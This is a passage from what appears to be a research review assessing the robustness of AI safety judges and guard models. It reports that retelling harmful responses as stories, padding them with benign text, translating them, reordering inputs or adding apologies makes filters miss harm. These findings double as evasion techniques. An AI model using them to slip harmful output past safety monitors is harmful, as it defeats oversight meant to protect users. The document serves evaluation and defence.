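| Response, 2 copies | 0.850 | 1.981 |
| Response, 4 copies | 1.831 | 2.948 |
| Both, 2 copies | 0.753 | 2.493 |

The average score fell as the number of copies rose, which means these models rated repeated text as more harmful. This effect would hinder an attacker trying to evade a filter, but it would inflate the measured success rate of any attack that makes a model repeat itself.

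In the cluster test, the researchers took the 100 pairs that each reward model rated safest and the 100 it rated most harmful. Within each group, they joined two randomly chosen pairs at a time to make 1,000 combinations. Many combinations of two safe pairs scored well below the average of their parts. For each GPT judge, the researchers took 50 pairs that the judge had scored 4 or 5 and joined them into 1,000 random sets of four. GPT-3.5 gave 203 of its sets a score of 1 or 2, which means safe, while GPT-4o gave such a score to only two of its sets.

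Two other flip rates in the paper for the same test do not quite match these counts. One caption gives GPT-3.5 a rate of about 30 per cent without naming the test. GPT-3.5 flipped more often as the sets grew, so this rate probably comes from sets of 8 or 16. The paper also puts GPT-4o's rate below 0.1 per cent, although 2 in 1,000 is 0.2 per cent. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison between the judges.

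For the permutation test, each GPT judge had a pool of 50 harmful pairs, 25 pairs with a score of 3, and 50 safe pairs. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of each size from the pool. The table shows the share of sets that the judge labelled safe. The GPT-3.5 figures are sums of the published score counts.

| Judge and size of set | Safest pairs first | Random order | Most harmful pairs first |
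|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 8 pairs | 98.9% | 86.8–90.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5, 16 pairs | 99.7% | 89.1–90.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o, 16 pairs | 80.3% | about 40% | 1% |

Reversing the order flipped GPT-3.5's decision on 24.4 per cent of the sets of 8 and 45.9 per cent of the sets of 16. GPT-4o, which had almost never flipped in the cluster test, went from labelling four in five sets safe to one in a hundred. A metric can therefore pass one consistency test and fail another badly. A caption gives different figures for GPT-4o, 60 per cent safe with the safe content first and 10 per cent in random order. These figures are probably for sets of 4 or 8, since GPT-4o's positional bias grew with the length of the input.

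Order had much less effect on the reward models. Fandina and colleagues give an average distance between orders of 0.064 for DeBERTa and 0.097 for Pythia, though the distances they list for Pythia actually average 0.233. Even 0.233 is small compared with the distance of 1.981 produced by one extra copy of the response. But these distances compare whole distributions, so they could be zero even if scores rose for half the sets and fell by matching amounts for the other half. The flip rates for GPT-3.5 are stronger evidence because they count changes in individual sets.

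### What a mixed input should score

All three tests assume that certain changes should leave a score alone, and that assumption depends on what the metric is for. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, make this point about language-model judges in general. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage, so no single rule about longer texts fits both. They examined an existing set of seven ready-made tests, applied to judges of five different qualities, which gave 35 combinations. In 10 of these, the expected result did not suit what the judge was supposed to measure. (A panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts decided this, not people.)

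The reward models' drift under repetition is a case of such a mismatch. People have good reason to dislike an answer that repeats itself four times, so a model of their preferences should score it lower. Boag and colleagues would likewise have marked down a translation metric that failed to penalise a duplicated phrase. But the drift shows that a preference score is a poor substitute for a harmfulness score, since it falls when the text gets worse in ways unrelated to harm.

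At least two rules for scoring mixed inputs are defensible. A filter has to protect readers from the worst part of a text, so it should use the maximum of the separate scores. A developer who wants to describe a model's typical behaviour might prefer the average. For pairs A to D, the maximum is 5 and the average is 3.

The cluster test mostly avoids the problem. If four pairs each score 4 or 5, their maximum and their average both lie between 4 and 5, so a joined score of 1 or 2 breaks both rules. It also breaks a weaker rule that Ludwick and Hsiao use for toxicity, which says that adding toxic text must not lower the score by more than a small allowance for noise. In one of their examples, they follow a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood energy programme with one comparing the residents' association to a daycare room. The rule allows the score to stay the same or go up. GPT-3.5's flips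 break even this rule, because adding three harmful pairs to a harmful pair lowered the score to safe.

The permutation test doesn't need a rule for labelling mixed inputs, because any reasonable rule would give both orders the same true label. The maximum, the average and the number of harmful pairs are the same in every order. If the verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. On the sets of 16, GPT-3.5's verdict changed in 459 of 1,000 comparisons, so at least 459 of the 2,000 verdicts were wrong, an error rate of at least about 23 per cent. Order could matter in a real conversation where a later answer withdraws an earlier one, but these pairs are unrelated.

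The results in random order deserve more attention than the paper gives them, because they can be checked against both rules. Two in five pairs in the pool were harmful by the judge's own scores. The chance that a random set of 16 contains none of them is about 0.6¹⁶, or 0.03 per cent, so almost every set is harmful under the maximum rule. Yet GPT-3.5 labelled about 90 per cent of the sets safe and GPT-4o about 40 per cent. Under the averaging rule, most sets should score around 3, because the mean score of the pool must lie between 2.6 and 3.4. But GPT-3.5 gave a 3 to at most 30 sets in 1,000 and a 1 to nearly 800. So besides its positional bias, GPT-3.5 strongly tended to label long mixed inputs safe in any order.

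GPT-4o labelled 40 per cent of the randomly ordered sets safe. A judge that looked only at the first pair would do the same, because two in five pairs in the pool were safe. When the safest pairs came first, such a judge would label nearly every set safe, and GPT-4o labelled 80 per cent safe. The start of a set therefore seems to have strongly influenced GPT-4o's label without fully determining it.

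The judges' instructions may have contributed to the positional bias. Fandina and colleagues adapted them from earlier work in which a judge rates one request and one response. The judge must first give an overview of "the user's primary intent", but a set of 16 unrelated requests has no primary intent. A judge that took the first request as the primary one would show this bias. The layout is also unlike a conversation, since all 16 requests come before all 16 answers, and many answers break off mid-sentence. The experiment doesn't show how much of the bias would remain if the instructions were written for several exchanges, or if each answer followed its own request.

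### Truncation, sampling and the choice of pairs

Joined text can exceed a model's input limit, in which case the end may be truncated. The limit was 512 tokens for the DeBERTa model and 1,024 for the Pythia model. Two copies of a 100-token answer take up about 200 tokens, well within both limits, and for Pythia they already produce 61 per cent of the shift found with 16 copies. Sixteen copies of a full-length answer would come to 1,600 tokens, so truncation could have affected that measurement. But the shift had almost levelled off by then, going from 3.101 at 8 copies to 3.233 at 16, so truncation explains little of the drift. The GPT judges accepted 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, far more than the sets of 16 contained.

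Random variation between runs is a more serious worry. The researchers ran the GPT judges at the default temperature, at which a model samples its words with some randomness, so the same input can receive different scores. They fixed the random seed, but that does little to control this variation when responses are reordered, because reordering changes the input.

Chance explains few of the flips in the permutation test. Random variation alone would produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. With sets of 8, GPT-3.5 gave a harmful score to 248 sets when the most harmful pairs came first and to only 8 when the safest came first. At most 8 sets can therefore have been scored harmful only when the safest pairs came first, so chance would account for at most about 16 of the 244 flips. With sets of 16, at most 2 of the 459 flips can have gone in that direction.

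GPT-3.5's 203 flips in the cluster test cannot be checked this way, because the test's design allowed flips in only one direction. The natural control would have been to score the same joined sets several times, or to rescore the 50 single pairs, some of which may have received a 4 or 5 by chance on the first run. GPT-4o flipped only twice at the same settings, so default sampling does not make every judge flip often, but GPT-3.5 may have been noisier.

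Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have been right about the joined sets and wrong about the single pairs. A joined set is safe only if all four of its pairs are. If a share *w* of the 50 pairs were false alarms, about *w*⁴ of the sets would be safe, and *w*⁴ = 0.203 gives a *w* of about 0.67. About two thirds of GPT-3.5's harmful verdicts on single pairs would then have been wrong, which would be at least as damaging to its reputation as a judge.

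Each sample is also effectively smaller than 1,000, because the sets of four were drawn from only 50 pairs. Each pair appears in about 80 sets, so a few oddly scored pairs could cause many flips. Each judge was tested on pairs it had itself scored 4 or 5, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o scored different pairs. If GPT-3.5's 50 pairs were milder, that would explain part of the difference between 203 and 2, but a hundredfold difference is hard to explain by the pairs alone.

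All the responses came from one small model and one set of prompts. Fandina and colleagues acknowledge the single set of prompts as a limitation.

### Order and length in guard models and judges of 2025 and 2026

Later tests have found related weaknesses in metrics that use newer models than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) in effect ran a repetition test on 15 guard-model set-ups, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. They repeated a harmful text to fill lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the guard models flagged 85.4 per cent of the inputs at the shortest length and 67.5 per cent at the longest. The inputs contained only text from harmful samples, and the models ran at temperature 0, so neither harmless padding nor random sampling explains the decline. The researchers attribute it to effects of length itself, such as limits on how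 much text a model can process. When they surrounded the harmful text with harmless text instead, detection fell much further.

Chen and colleagues also placed a harmful passage at five positions in a long harmless text. The guard models detected it more reliably at the beginning or end than in the middle. At 16,384 words, the gap was about 31 percentage points for prompts and 18 for responses. For responses, detection was best at the beginning at every length, which matches GPT-4o's tendency to judge text harmful when harmful content came first. PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard performed fairly well at every position, but WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly all harmful passages at 8,192 words and above.

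A similar pattern appears when general language models have to pick out individual sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them and asked three small open models to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The models generally found harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning and missed more as the input grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. When shown one sentence at a time, they instead flagged too many as harmful. Llama 3 flagged 71 per cent of the sentences in a hate-speech dataset in which 38 per cent were hateful. Joining texts can thus change the balance between false alarms and misses as well as the total number of errors.

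One remedy is to score long texts in segments. Chen and colleagues cut each input into segments of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard model on every segment and labelled the input unsafe if the model flagged any of them. This applies the maximum rule and removes most of the effect of order, since the guard model sees each segment on its own. When they adjusted the segment length to the length and type of the input, the average F1 of six guard models on the main benchmark rose from 64.9 to 82.0 per cent. The method takes more computation, and every extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. It can also separate an answer from the context that makes it harmful. On inputs of only 256 words, segmenting lowered F1 slightly.

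Studies of long conversations must choose whether to score the whole conversation or score it in parts. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) uses Llama Guard 4 as its judge throughout, to reduce variability between evaluations, and reports that models become less safe as a user persists with a harmful request. However, the error rate of a single judge can still vary with the input. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 detected 55.5 per cent of harmful texts in 256-word inputs but only 25.1 per cent in 1,024-word inputs padded with harmless text. The conversation study reports the opposite risk, that an increasingly hostile exchange could sway the verdict on the latest answer. As an initial check, it compares scores for the full conversation with scores for single turns.

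There is less evidence on newer prompted judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) swapped the order of two long answers and asked judges which was better. How often a judge's two verdicts conflicted varied substantially between models and between datasets. This test compared the quality of two separate answers, so it doesn't show how the same judges would rate harm in a single joined text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) keeps the response fixed and changes the wording of the policy the judge applies. It also proposes a "Judge Card" on which a benchmark would report its judge's consistency alongside its accuracy. Neither study repeats the sorted-order test on a successor to GPT-4o, which would require only a set of scored responses and a few thousand calls to the judge.

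## Rewriting harmful responses in another style

Fandina and colleagues joined, repeated and reordered responses but kept their wording. Eiras and colleagues at Dynamo AI rewrote responses in a new style and measured how often four guard models then missed the harm. When a language model retold the responses as stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 18 of 50 harmful ones, up from 6 before the retelling.

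### The rewriting and the second set of labels

Eiras and colleagues had Mistral Nemo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, rewrite each of the 50 harmful and 50 safe JailbreakBench responses in their random sample as a list of at least three bullet points, as a formal news report and as a story. They instructed it to keep the meaning, keywords and information. In one example, a plain list of two ways to infiltrate a government agency became an ornate tale about shadowy figures but still included both methods.

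A rewriting model may not follow such instructions. It could leave out the details that made a response dangerous, or turn them into a general warning, and a guard model would then be right to label the new version safe. To check for this, the annotator relabelled all 300 rewritten responses without seeing the old labels, since someone who sees "harmful" beside a text may simply confirm it. Only one label, on a news report, differed from the old one.

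The check was limited because it relied on one annotator and a binary label. A story could contain half as much usable detail as the original and still count as harmful. Retelling a borderline response as a story could also push it below the threshold of HarmBench's classifier. A developer whose policy exempts fiction might accept some of the stories.

### Error rates in each style

The table gives the number of errors out of 50, calculated from the published rates, with the rate in brackets.

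| Guard model | Error | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Missed (FNR) | 6 (0.12) | 7 (0.14) | 12 (0.24) | 18 (0.36) |
| | Wrongly flagged (FPR) | 11 (0.22) | 8 (0.16) | 10 (0.20) | 7 (0.14) |
| ShieldGemma | Missed (FNR) | 25 (0.50) | 24 (0.48) | 26 (0.52) | 35 (0.70) |
| | Wrongly flagged (FPR) | 5 (0.10) | 5 (0.10) | 4 (0.08) | 2 (0.04) |
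| Llama Guard 3 | Missed (FNR) | 2 (0.04) | 1 (0.02) | 2 (0.04) | 1 (0.02) |
| | Wrongly flagged (FPR) | 6 (0.12) | 6 (0.12) | 8 (0.16) | 9 (0.18) |
| WildGuard | Missed (FNR) | 1 (0.02) | 1 (0.02) | 1 (0.02) | 6 (0.12) |
| | Wrongly flagged (FPR) | 6 (0.12) | 5 (0.10) | 5 (0.10) | 3 (0.06) |

Rewriting responses as stories raised the FNR by 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (Eiras and colleagues' text gives WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but that is its new rate.) All three models also wrongly flagged fewer safe responses, so they flagged fewer responses overall. HarmBench's classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original responses but only 39 of the stories. A lower cut-off might therefore catch some of the harmful stories that were missed. Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more responses when they were rewritten as stories, with one fewer miss and three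 more false alarms.

Accuracy understates the increase in missed harmful responses. For HarmBench's classifier, it fell only from 0.83 to 0.75 because four fewer false alarms partly offset the 12 extra misses.

Eiras and colleagues also report that bullet points improved the accuracy of all four models. However, HarmBench's classifier classified only two more responses correctly, and the others only one more each, which is too little to show that bullet points help.

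The models' error rates on the original responses may be lower than they would be on unfamiliar ones. Eiras and colleagues note that part of the comparison set comes from HarmBench, and that the other three models came out after JailbreakBench had published the set. Their developers could have trained on the same responses or similar ones. The rewritten versions were new to every model, so some of the extra misses may have occurred because the responses were unfamiliar rather than because they were written as stories.

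### What 50 harmful responses can establish

Eiras and colleagues omitted error bars because they ran every model at temperature 0. That setting addresses variation between runs but not sampling error, which arises because another random sample of 50 harmful responses would have contained easier or harder cases.

The next table gives 95 per cent Wilson confidence intervals for the four main changes under the story style. The last column shows the range of possible p-values from an exact McNemar test. This test uses only the responses whose verdict changed, and calculates the probability that chance would produce a split between the two directions at least as uneven as the one observed.

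| Change | Original | Story | Possible p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, missed | 12% (6–24%) | 36% (24–50%) | 0.0005 to 0.02 |
| ShieldGemma, missed | 50% (37–63%) | 70% (56–81%) | 0.002 to 0.15 |
| WildGuard, missed | 2% (0.4–10%) | 12% (6–24%) | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged | 12% (6–24%) | 18% (10–31%) | 0.25 to 0.61 |

The p-values are ranges because Eiras and colleagues published totals, not the verdict on each response in each style. The 12 extra misses by HarmBench's classifier could mean that 12 verdicts changed to safe and none to harmful, or that 18 changed to safe and 6 to harmful.

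The p-value for HarmBench's classifier is below the usual threshold of 0.05 in either case. ShieldGemma's is below it only if at most five verdicts changed from safe to harmful. The changes for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 could be due to chance regardless of how the individual verdicts changed.

Even the HarmBench result needs some caution. The experiment contains 24 such comparisons (four models, three styles and two kinds of error), so about one could have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. With a strict correction that divides the threshold by 24, the result holds only if at most one verdict changed from safe to harmful. It is still the best supported of the four, and the news style also increased the same classifier's misses, from 6 to 12.

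Eiras and colleagues could have used a larger sample, but they left out 60 of JailbreakBench's 110 harmful responses to balance the two classes. Balance makes accuracy easier to interpret, but the FNR depends only on the harmful responses. If WildGuard had shown the same rates on 100 harmful responses, rewriting them would have raised its misses from 2 to 12, and the p-value would have been at most 0.013.

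The usual formula for error bars is also unreliable with so few cases. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that methods based on the central limit theorem, which treat the error in an average as bell-shaped, usually make error bars far too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred items. For WildGuard's one miss in 50 cases, the formula gives an interval from −2 to 6 per cent. A negative error rate is impossible, and the upper end is well below the 10 per cent that Wilson's method gives.

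When Eiras and colleagues placed benign text around harmful responses that they left unchanged, WildGuard's FNR rose from 0.02, the lowest of the models tested, to 1.00, meaning it missed every harmful response. This increase is far too large to be a sampling accident. The FNR of HarmBench's classifier did not increase.

### Paraphrase and tone in later tests

Later researchers have tested other guard models with paraphrases, added sentences and translations, though none of the studies below repeats the story test on a newer model. In *Guarding the Meaning* (November 2025), Pinneri and Louizos tested Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1, each in two sizes. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write several paraphrases of each response, then counted how many responses had at least one paraphrase on the other side of the cut-off. This measure goes up with the number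 of paraphrases, so it isn't comparable with the error rates above.

Rewriting flipped the ratings of 36 to 75 per cent of the responses that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the model, but fewer than 1 per cent of those it had confidently rated safe. The groups rated unsafe were probably very small, since several of the published rates are round figures such as 50, 60 and 75 per cent. More unusual styles, including legalese, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk, flipped between 6 and 49 per cent of the confidently safe ratings.

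Some of these flips are clearly errors. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, though both are harmless refusals. Others may not be errors, because the same model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the meaning. In one case it turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase excludes only people without permission, not everyone, so the new score may well be right.

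Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At their chosen threshold, only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. Requiring very high confidence raised this to 92 per cent, but the filter then found only 7 per cent of the similar pairs. Eiras and colleagues had people relabel every rewritten response, so their smaller study gives better evidence that a changed verdict was wrong.

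Pinneri and Louizos also tried to repair the models by training them to give all paraphrases of a response a common score. Using the average as the common score made flips rarer, but the models drifted towards calling everything safe and became less accurate. A more cautious target, usually below the middle of the scores, cut the average flip rate of the larger Llama Guard 3 from 45 to 25 per cent and raised its accuracy on a separate human-labelled test from 72.5 to 74.5 per cent. The improvement carried over only partly to unseen styles. For confidently safe responses, the flip rate of the larger Llama Guard 3 rose from 6.5 to 10 per cent after training, and that of the larger Granite Guardian from 19 to 27 per cent.

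Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided changing the meaning of replies by leaving each one intact and adding a fixed sentence or short passage before or after it. They used 300 harmful replies from JailbreakBench's archive and included two newer guard models. One of the additions changed 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct verdicts (12.3 per cent) from harmful to safe. Over all 300 replies, only one verdict changed the other way. The changes were stable, with 11.9 per cent of the verdicts changing in all three repeated runs.

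The additions had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. None changed more than 1.2 per cent of its verdicts, which is less than the 1.5 per cent of replies on which its verdicts were inconsistent across three runs on the same input. Additions that changed only the tone, without making any new claim, also had little effect on Llama Guard 4, at 1.7 per cent. Two annotators examined 100 changed verdicts from seven of the eight judges in the study and confirmed 90 as errors. In the other 10, the benchmark's label was wrong.

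Small samples remain common. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers tested four general models as judges on ten hand-picked HarmBench items. The judges gave the expected verdict on 72 per cent of paraphrases on average, but on only 50 to 62 per cent of versions with altered spacing or indentation. The researchers conclude that changes to formatting affect judges' verdicts more than rewording does.

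But the judges scored only 68 per cent on exact copies, so much of the apparent effect of rewriting was present before the text was changed. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, the order was reversed, and the judges scored 58 per cent on paraphrases and 73 to 83 per cent on formatting changes. The individual HarmBench scores for formatting are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each judge gave 15 verdicts per test. If a judge got 8 of 15 right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy is 30 to 75 per cent.

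### Changing the language

Translation changes the surface of a text more than a new style does. Llama Guard 3 missed only 2 of the 50 harmful English responses in the sample used by Eiras and colleagues, but on a multilingual set in *SingGuard* (2026), its recall on responses was 0.57, an FNR of 0.43. The two sets also differ in their requests and in the models that answered, so language may not explain the whole gap.

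In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) isolated the effect of language in a related task. An agent guard reads a user's request and what an AI agent has done so far, then decides whether to allow the agent's next action. For 1,220 labelled steps, they translated only the request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. As a control, they changed only the spacing of the request.

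Of the 19 guards, ShieldAgent, a 7-billion-parameter model, was affected most. It changed 12.1 per cent of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, 10.5 percentage points more than in the control. On average, the four guards built specifically for agents changed the largest share of their verdicts, while the largest general models changed very few. Rewording a request in English affected every guard less than translating it did.

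Many of ShieldAgent's flips in this test were corrections, since its false positive rate fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in every language. By contrast, the share of unsafe actions that Nemotron Nano 9B caught fell by 7.4 points when the request was in Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, but its verdicts also stayed the same when the researchers withheld the request, so its consistency doesn't show how well it reads Swahili.

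*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven guard models, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and WildGuard, on responses in Chinese. No model had both the highest recall and the fewest false alarms. All seven missed more harm when the request involved an acrostic, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful phrase. Other language models supplied most of the reference labels, and experts checked a sample. A guard model that makes the same mistakes as the labelling models would therefore look more accurate than it is.

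In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) measured five open systems, two of them current multilingual guard models, against individual native speakers. The test used pairs of similarly worded hateful and harmless sentences in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system distinguished hateful from harmless sentences less well than a native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. The test cases were short hate-speech examples rather than model responses, so the study doesn't show how the same guard models would handle a long harmful answer in those languages.

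## Apologies, length and repeated runs: consistency tests on prompted judges

Guard models label one response at a time, but to find out which of two models is safer, researchers often use a general language model to compare their responses. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested eleven such judges. When they added an apology to the start of a response and changed nothing else, GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the version with the apology safer than the original.

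### Eleven judges and five artifacts

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, of the AI company Cohere, had safety annotators write 576 prompts. They collected answers from five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and grouped the answers into 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse, and the rest concerned sexually explicit content, toxic language, misinformation and self-harm.

The judges were larger and smaller models from five families. Each received the prompt, two responses and two worked examples, and had to answer "Output (a)", "Output (b)" or "Tie" without explaining its choice. The temperature was 0 throughout.

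The researchers tested five artifacts, meaning surface features that may sway a verdict without changing how harmful the content is. These were an opening apology (such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"), an invented source, a closing offer of further help, a longer rewording and a change in the order of the two responses.

The researchers ran two tests with each artifact. In the identical-text test, a judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The net win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the altered copy minus the percentage in which it preferred the original. In the win-rate test, the researchers took pairs of responses from two different models, altered every response from one model, and measured how many percentage points that model's win rate moved. They ran each comparison in both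 orders and averaged the results, except when testing the effect of order itself.

| Judge | Apology, identical text | Longer wording, identical text | Apology, win-rate shift | Agreement with people | Votes changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −25 | 15 | 67% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −14 | 13 | 68% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | −9 | 12 | 69% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −12 | 10 | 66% | 0.9% |
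| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 8 | 6 | 71% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 1 | 12 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −5 | 4 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | −22 | 5 | 65% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | −5 | 1 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 62% | 0.7% |
| Command R | −49 | 8 | −8 | 62% | 1.6% |

### What the figure of 98 per cent measures

According to the paper's abstract, apologetic language alone can skew a judge's preferences by up to 98 per cent. This figure is GPT-4 Turbo's net win rate in the identical-text test. The paper's table gives it as 97, which means that GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology in at least 97 per cent of comparisons. The median judge's net win rate was 48. Command R chose the copy without the apology more often, and Command R Plus almost always rated the two copies as tied.

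This test measures how often a judge prefers an apology, but not how strongly. Suppose a judge gives each response a safety score, adds a small bonus for an apology, and calls a tie only when the scores are almost equal. A bonus just large enough to break a tie will make the judge choose the apologising copy every time, because the two texts are otherwise identical. Between two different responses, the same bonus matters only when their scores are already close.

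The win-rate test is closer to how researchers use judges, and its effects were much smaller. Adding an apology to the start of every response from one model raised its win rate by 6 points with the median judge and by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo, enough to turn an even contest into 65 to 35. In practice, two models differ only in how often they apologise. If one model's apology rate were 30 percentage points higher, its win rate with GPT-4 Turbo would rise by about 4.5 points, assuming the effect is the same for every response.

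Later papers sometimes quote only the larger figure, 98 per cent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models can "hack" safety metrics through their tone, but does not mention that the judge was comparing a text with itself.

Length mattered much less. Longer wording moved no model's win rate by more than about 2 points, and in the identical-text test most judges that had a preference chose the shorter version. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant take this as evidence against the common belief that judges favour long answers, since earlier studies had often added content along with length. But their instructions may have helped the judges ignore length, because one of the two worked examples pairs a response with a longer rewording of it and gives a tie as the correct answer. The judges saw no such example for apologies.

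Invented sources never gave a model a clear advantage and lowered its win rate by up to 8 points. The closing offer of help made almost no difference. Order changed win rates the most, by up to 29 points.

### When an apology is real evidence

Models usually apologise when they refuse, so a judge is arguably right to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Suppose half of all responses are harmful, and that 80 per cent of the safe ones but only 5 per cent of the harmful ones open with an apology. A response that opens with an apology then has about a 6 per cent chance of being harmful (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80)), so a judge that could see only the opening sentence should label it safe.

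But the judges saw the whole response. In the paper's example, the apology comes before ten tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real, and a user can post those tweets with or without it. Once a judge has read the tweets, the apology adds no information about their content.

A judge could reasonably change its verdict if it could not see or assess the rest of the response. In the concatenation tests by Fandina and colleagues, for example, the answers broke off after 100 tokens, and an apology at the start of a truncated answer makes it more likely that the missing part is a refusal. A judge could also reasonably change its verdict if the added words changed the message. For example, a conspiracy theory preceded by "I'm sorry, but there is no evidence for this" is presented as unfounded. The fixed apology in this experiment is only a statement that the chatbot cannot respond, and a response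 follows it.

A judge's policy could also give credit for reservations. Schwinn and colleagues had people rate responses from 1 to 5, with 5 for full compliance with a harmful request, 4 for compliance with disclaimers or doubts, and 3 for partial compliance with significant caveats. On that scale, a copy with an apology might deserve a slightly lower score than the original, so a judge that prefers the copy to a tie is not obviously wrong. This could justify much of the 98 per cent, and perhaps part of the win-rate shifts, since some of the apologies may have broken ties between equally safe responses.

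This argument does not justify changing a label from harmful to safe, because all three of those scores count as harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that small open models acting as judges often made this change when a refusal sentence came first. A human check of 80 changed verdicts found that the harmful content was still present in every case. The argument also cannot explain why Command R preferred responses without an apology, since judges that treat an apology as evidence should at least agree on what it indicates.

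### Agreement with people and the size of the judge

The judges agreed with the human majority on 62 to 71 per cent of pairs. These rates probably understate how well the judges recognise safety. When both responses were equally safe, the judges had to answer "Tie", but the annotators were encouraged to choose the better-quality response. Every such pair would count as a disagreement even if the judge and the annotators agreed about safety.

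Still, the instructions may not explain the whole gap. Two specialists agreed with each other on 97 per cent of the pairs about child sexual abuse, while the best judge agreed with them on 78 per cent.

Agreement with people is also weak evidence of robustness to artifacts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80 per cent of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, the set cannot distinguish a judge that detects safety from one that detects apologies. Command R Plus was the least affected by artifacts in the identical-text test but tied for the lowest agreement with people. A judge can easily combine the two, since one that always answered "Tie" would pass both artifact tests. Command R Plus did not always answer "Tie", because reversing the order of two different responses moved its win rates by 13 points.

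Larger judges were not consistently more robust. In the win-rate test, the larger model was less affected by apologies in four of the five families. The exception was the GPT-4 family, whose larger members were also the most biased of all judges. When the order changed, the smaller model did better in the Llama, Command and Mistral families and worse in the other two. Five families are too few to establish a rule about size, and the developers of the closed models have not published their sizes. But the results undermine the assumption that the most capable model available needs no testing.

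### RAND's test harness

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant designed their changes by hand. The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues at RAND released in February 2026, is an open-source program that generates such tests for any judge and benchmark. Some of its tests keep the meaning of a response. They paraphrase it, lengthen it, shorten it, change its blank lines, spacing or indentation, or submit exact copies. Another test, called a label flip, rewrites the response to reverse the correct verdict, so a reliable judge should change its answer.

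In RAND's experiments, GPT-4o mini rewrote the responses and Gemini 3 Pro checked that each new version had the intended label. If Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini did the check instead, so it sometimes checked its own rewrites. Human reviewers could then accept, edit or reject each item. They changed nothing in HarmBench or in FORTRESS, the national-security benchmark. Because the reviewers could see the intended label, their review is a weaker check than the blind relabelling by Eiras and colleagues.

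The researchers also used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out harmful tasks over several steps. One model planned changes to a record of an agent's actions, and another edited the record so that it either broke or satisfied the judge's rubric. These edits needed far more human correction. Reviewers altered 14 of the 16 records meant to break the rubric, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered.

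In the table, the HarmBench and FORTRESS figures are the average share of expected verdicts over all tests. The AgentHarm columns give errors on 16 violating and 16 compliant records, calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm, missed | AgentHarm, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.9% | 78.8% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 70.0% | 2 | 1 |
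| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 63.5% | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 60.5% | 69.4% | 5 | 1 |

Llama 4 Maverick did best or tied for best on all three benchmarks, and its cost per point of accuracy was roughly a twentieth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Dev and colleagues describe the judges as robust on HarmBench and FORTRESS, but that is a generous description of average scores of 60 to 79 per cent on a mostly yes-or-no question.

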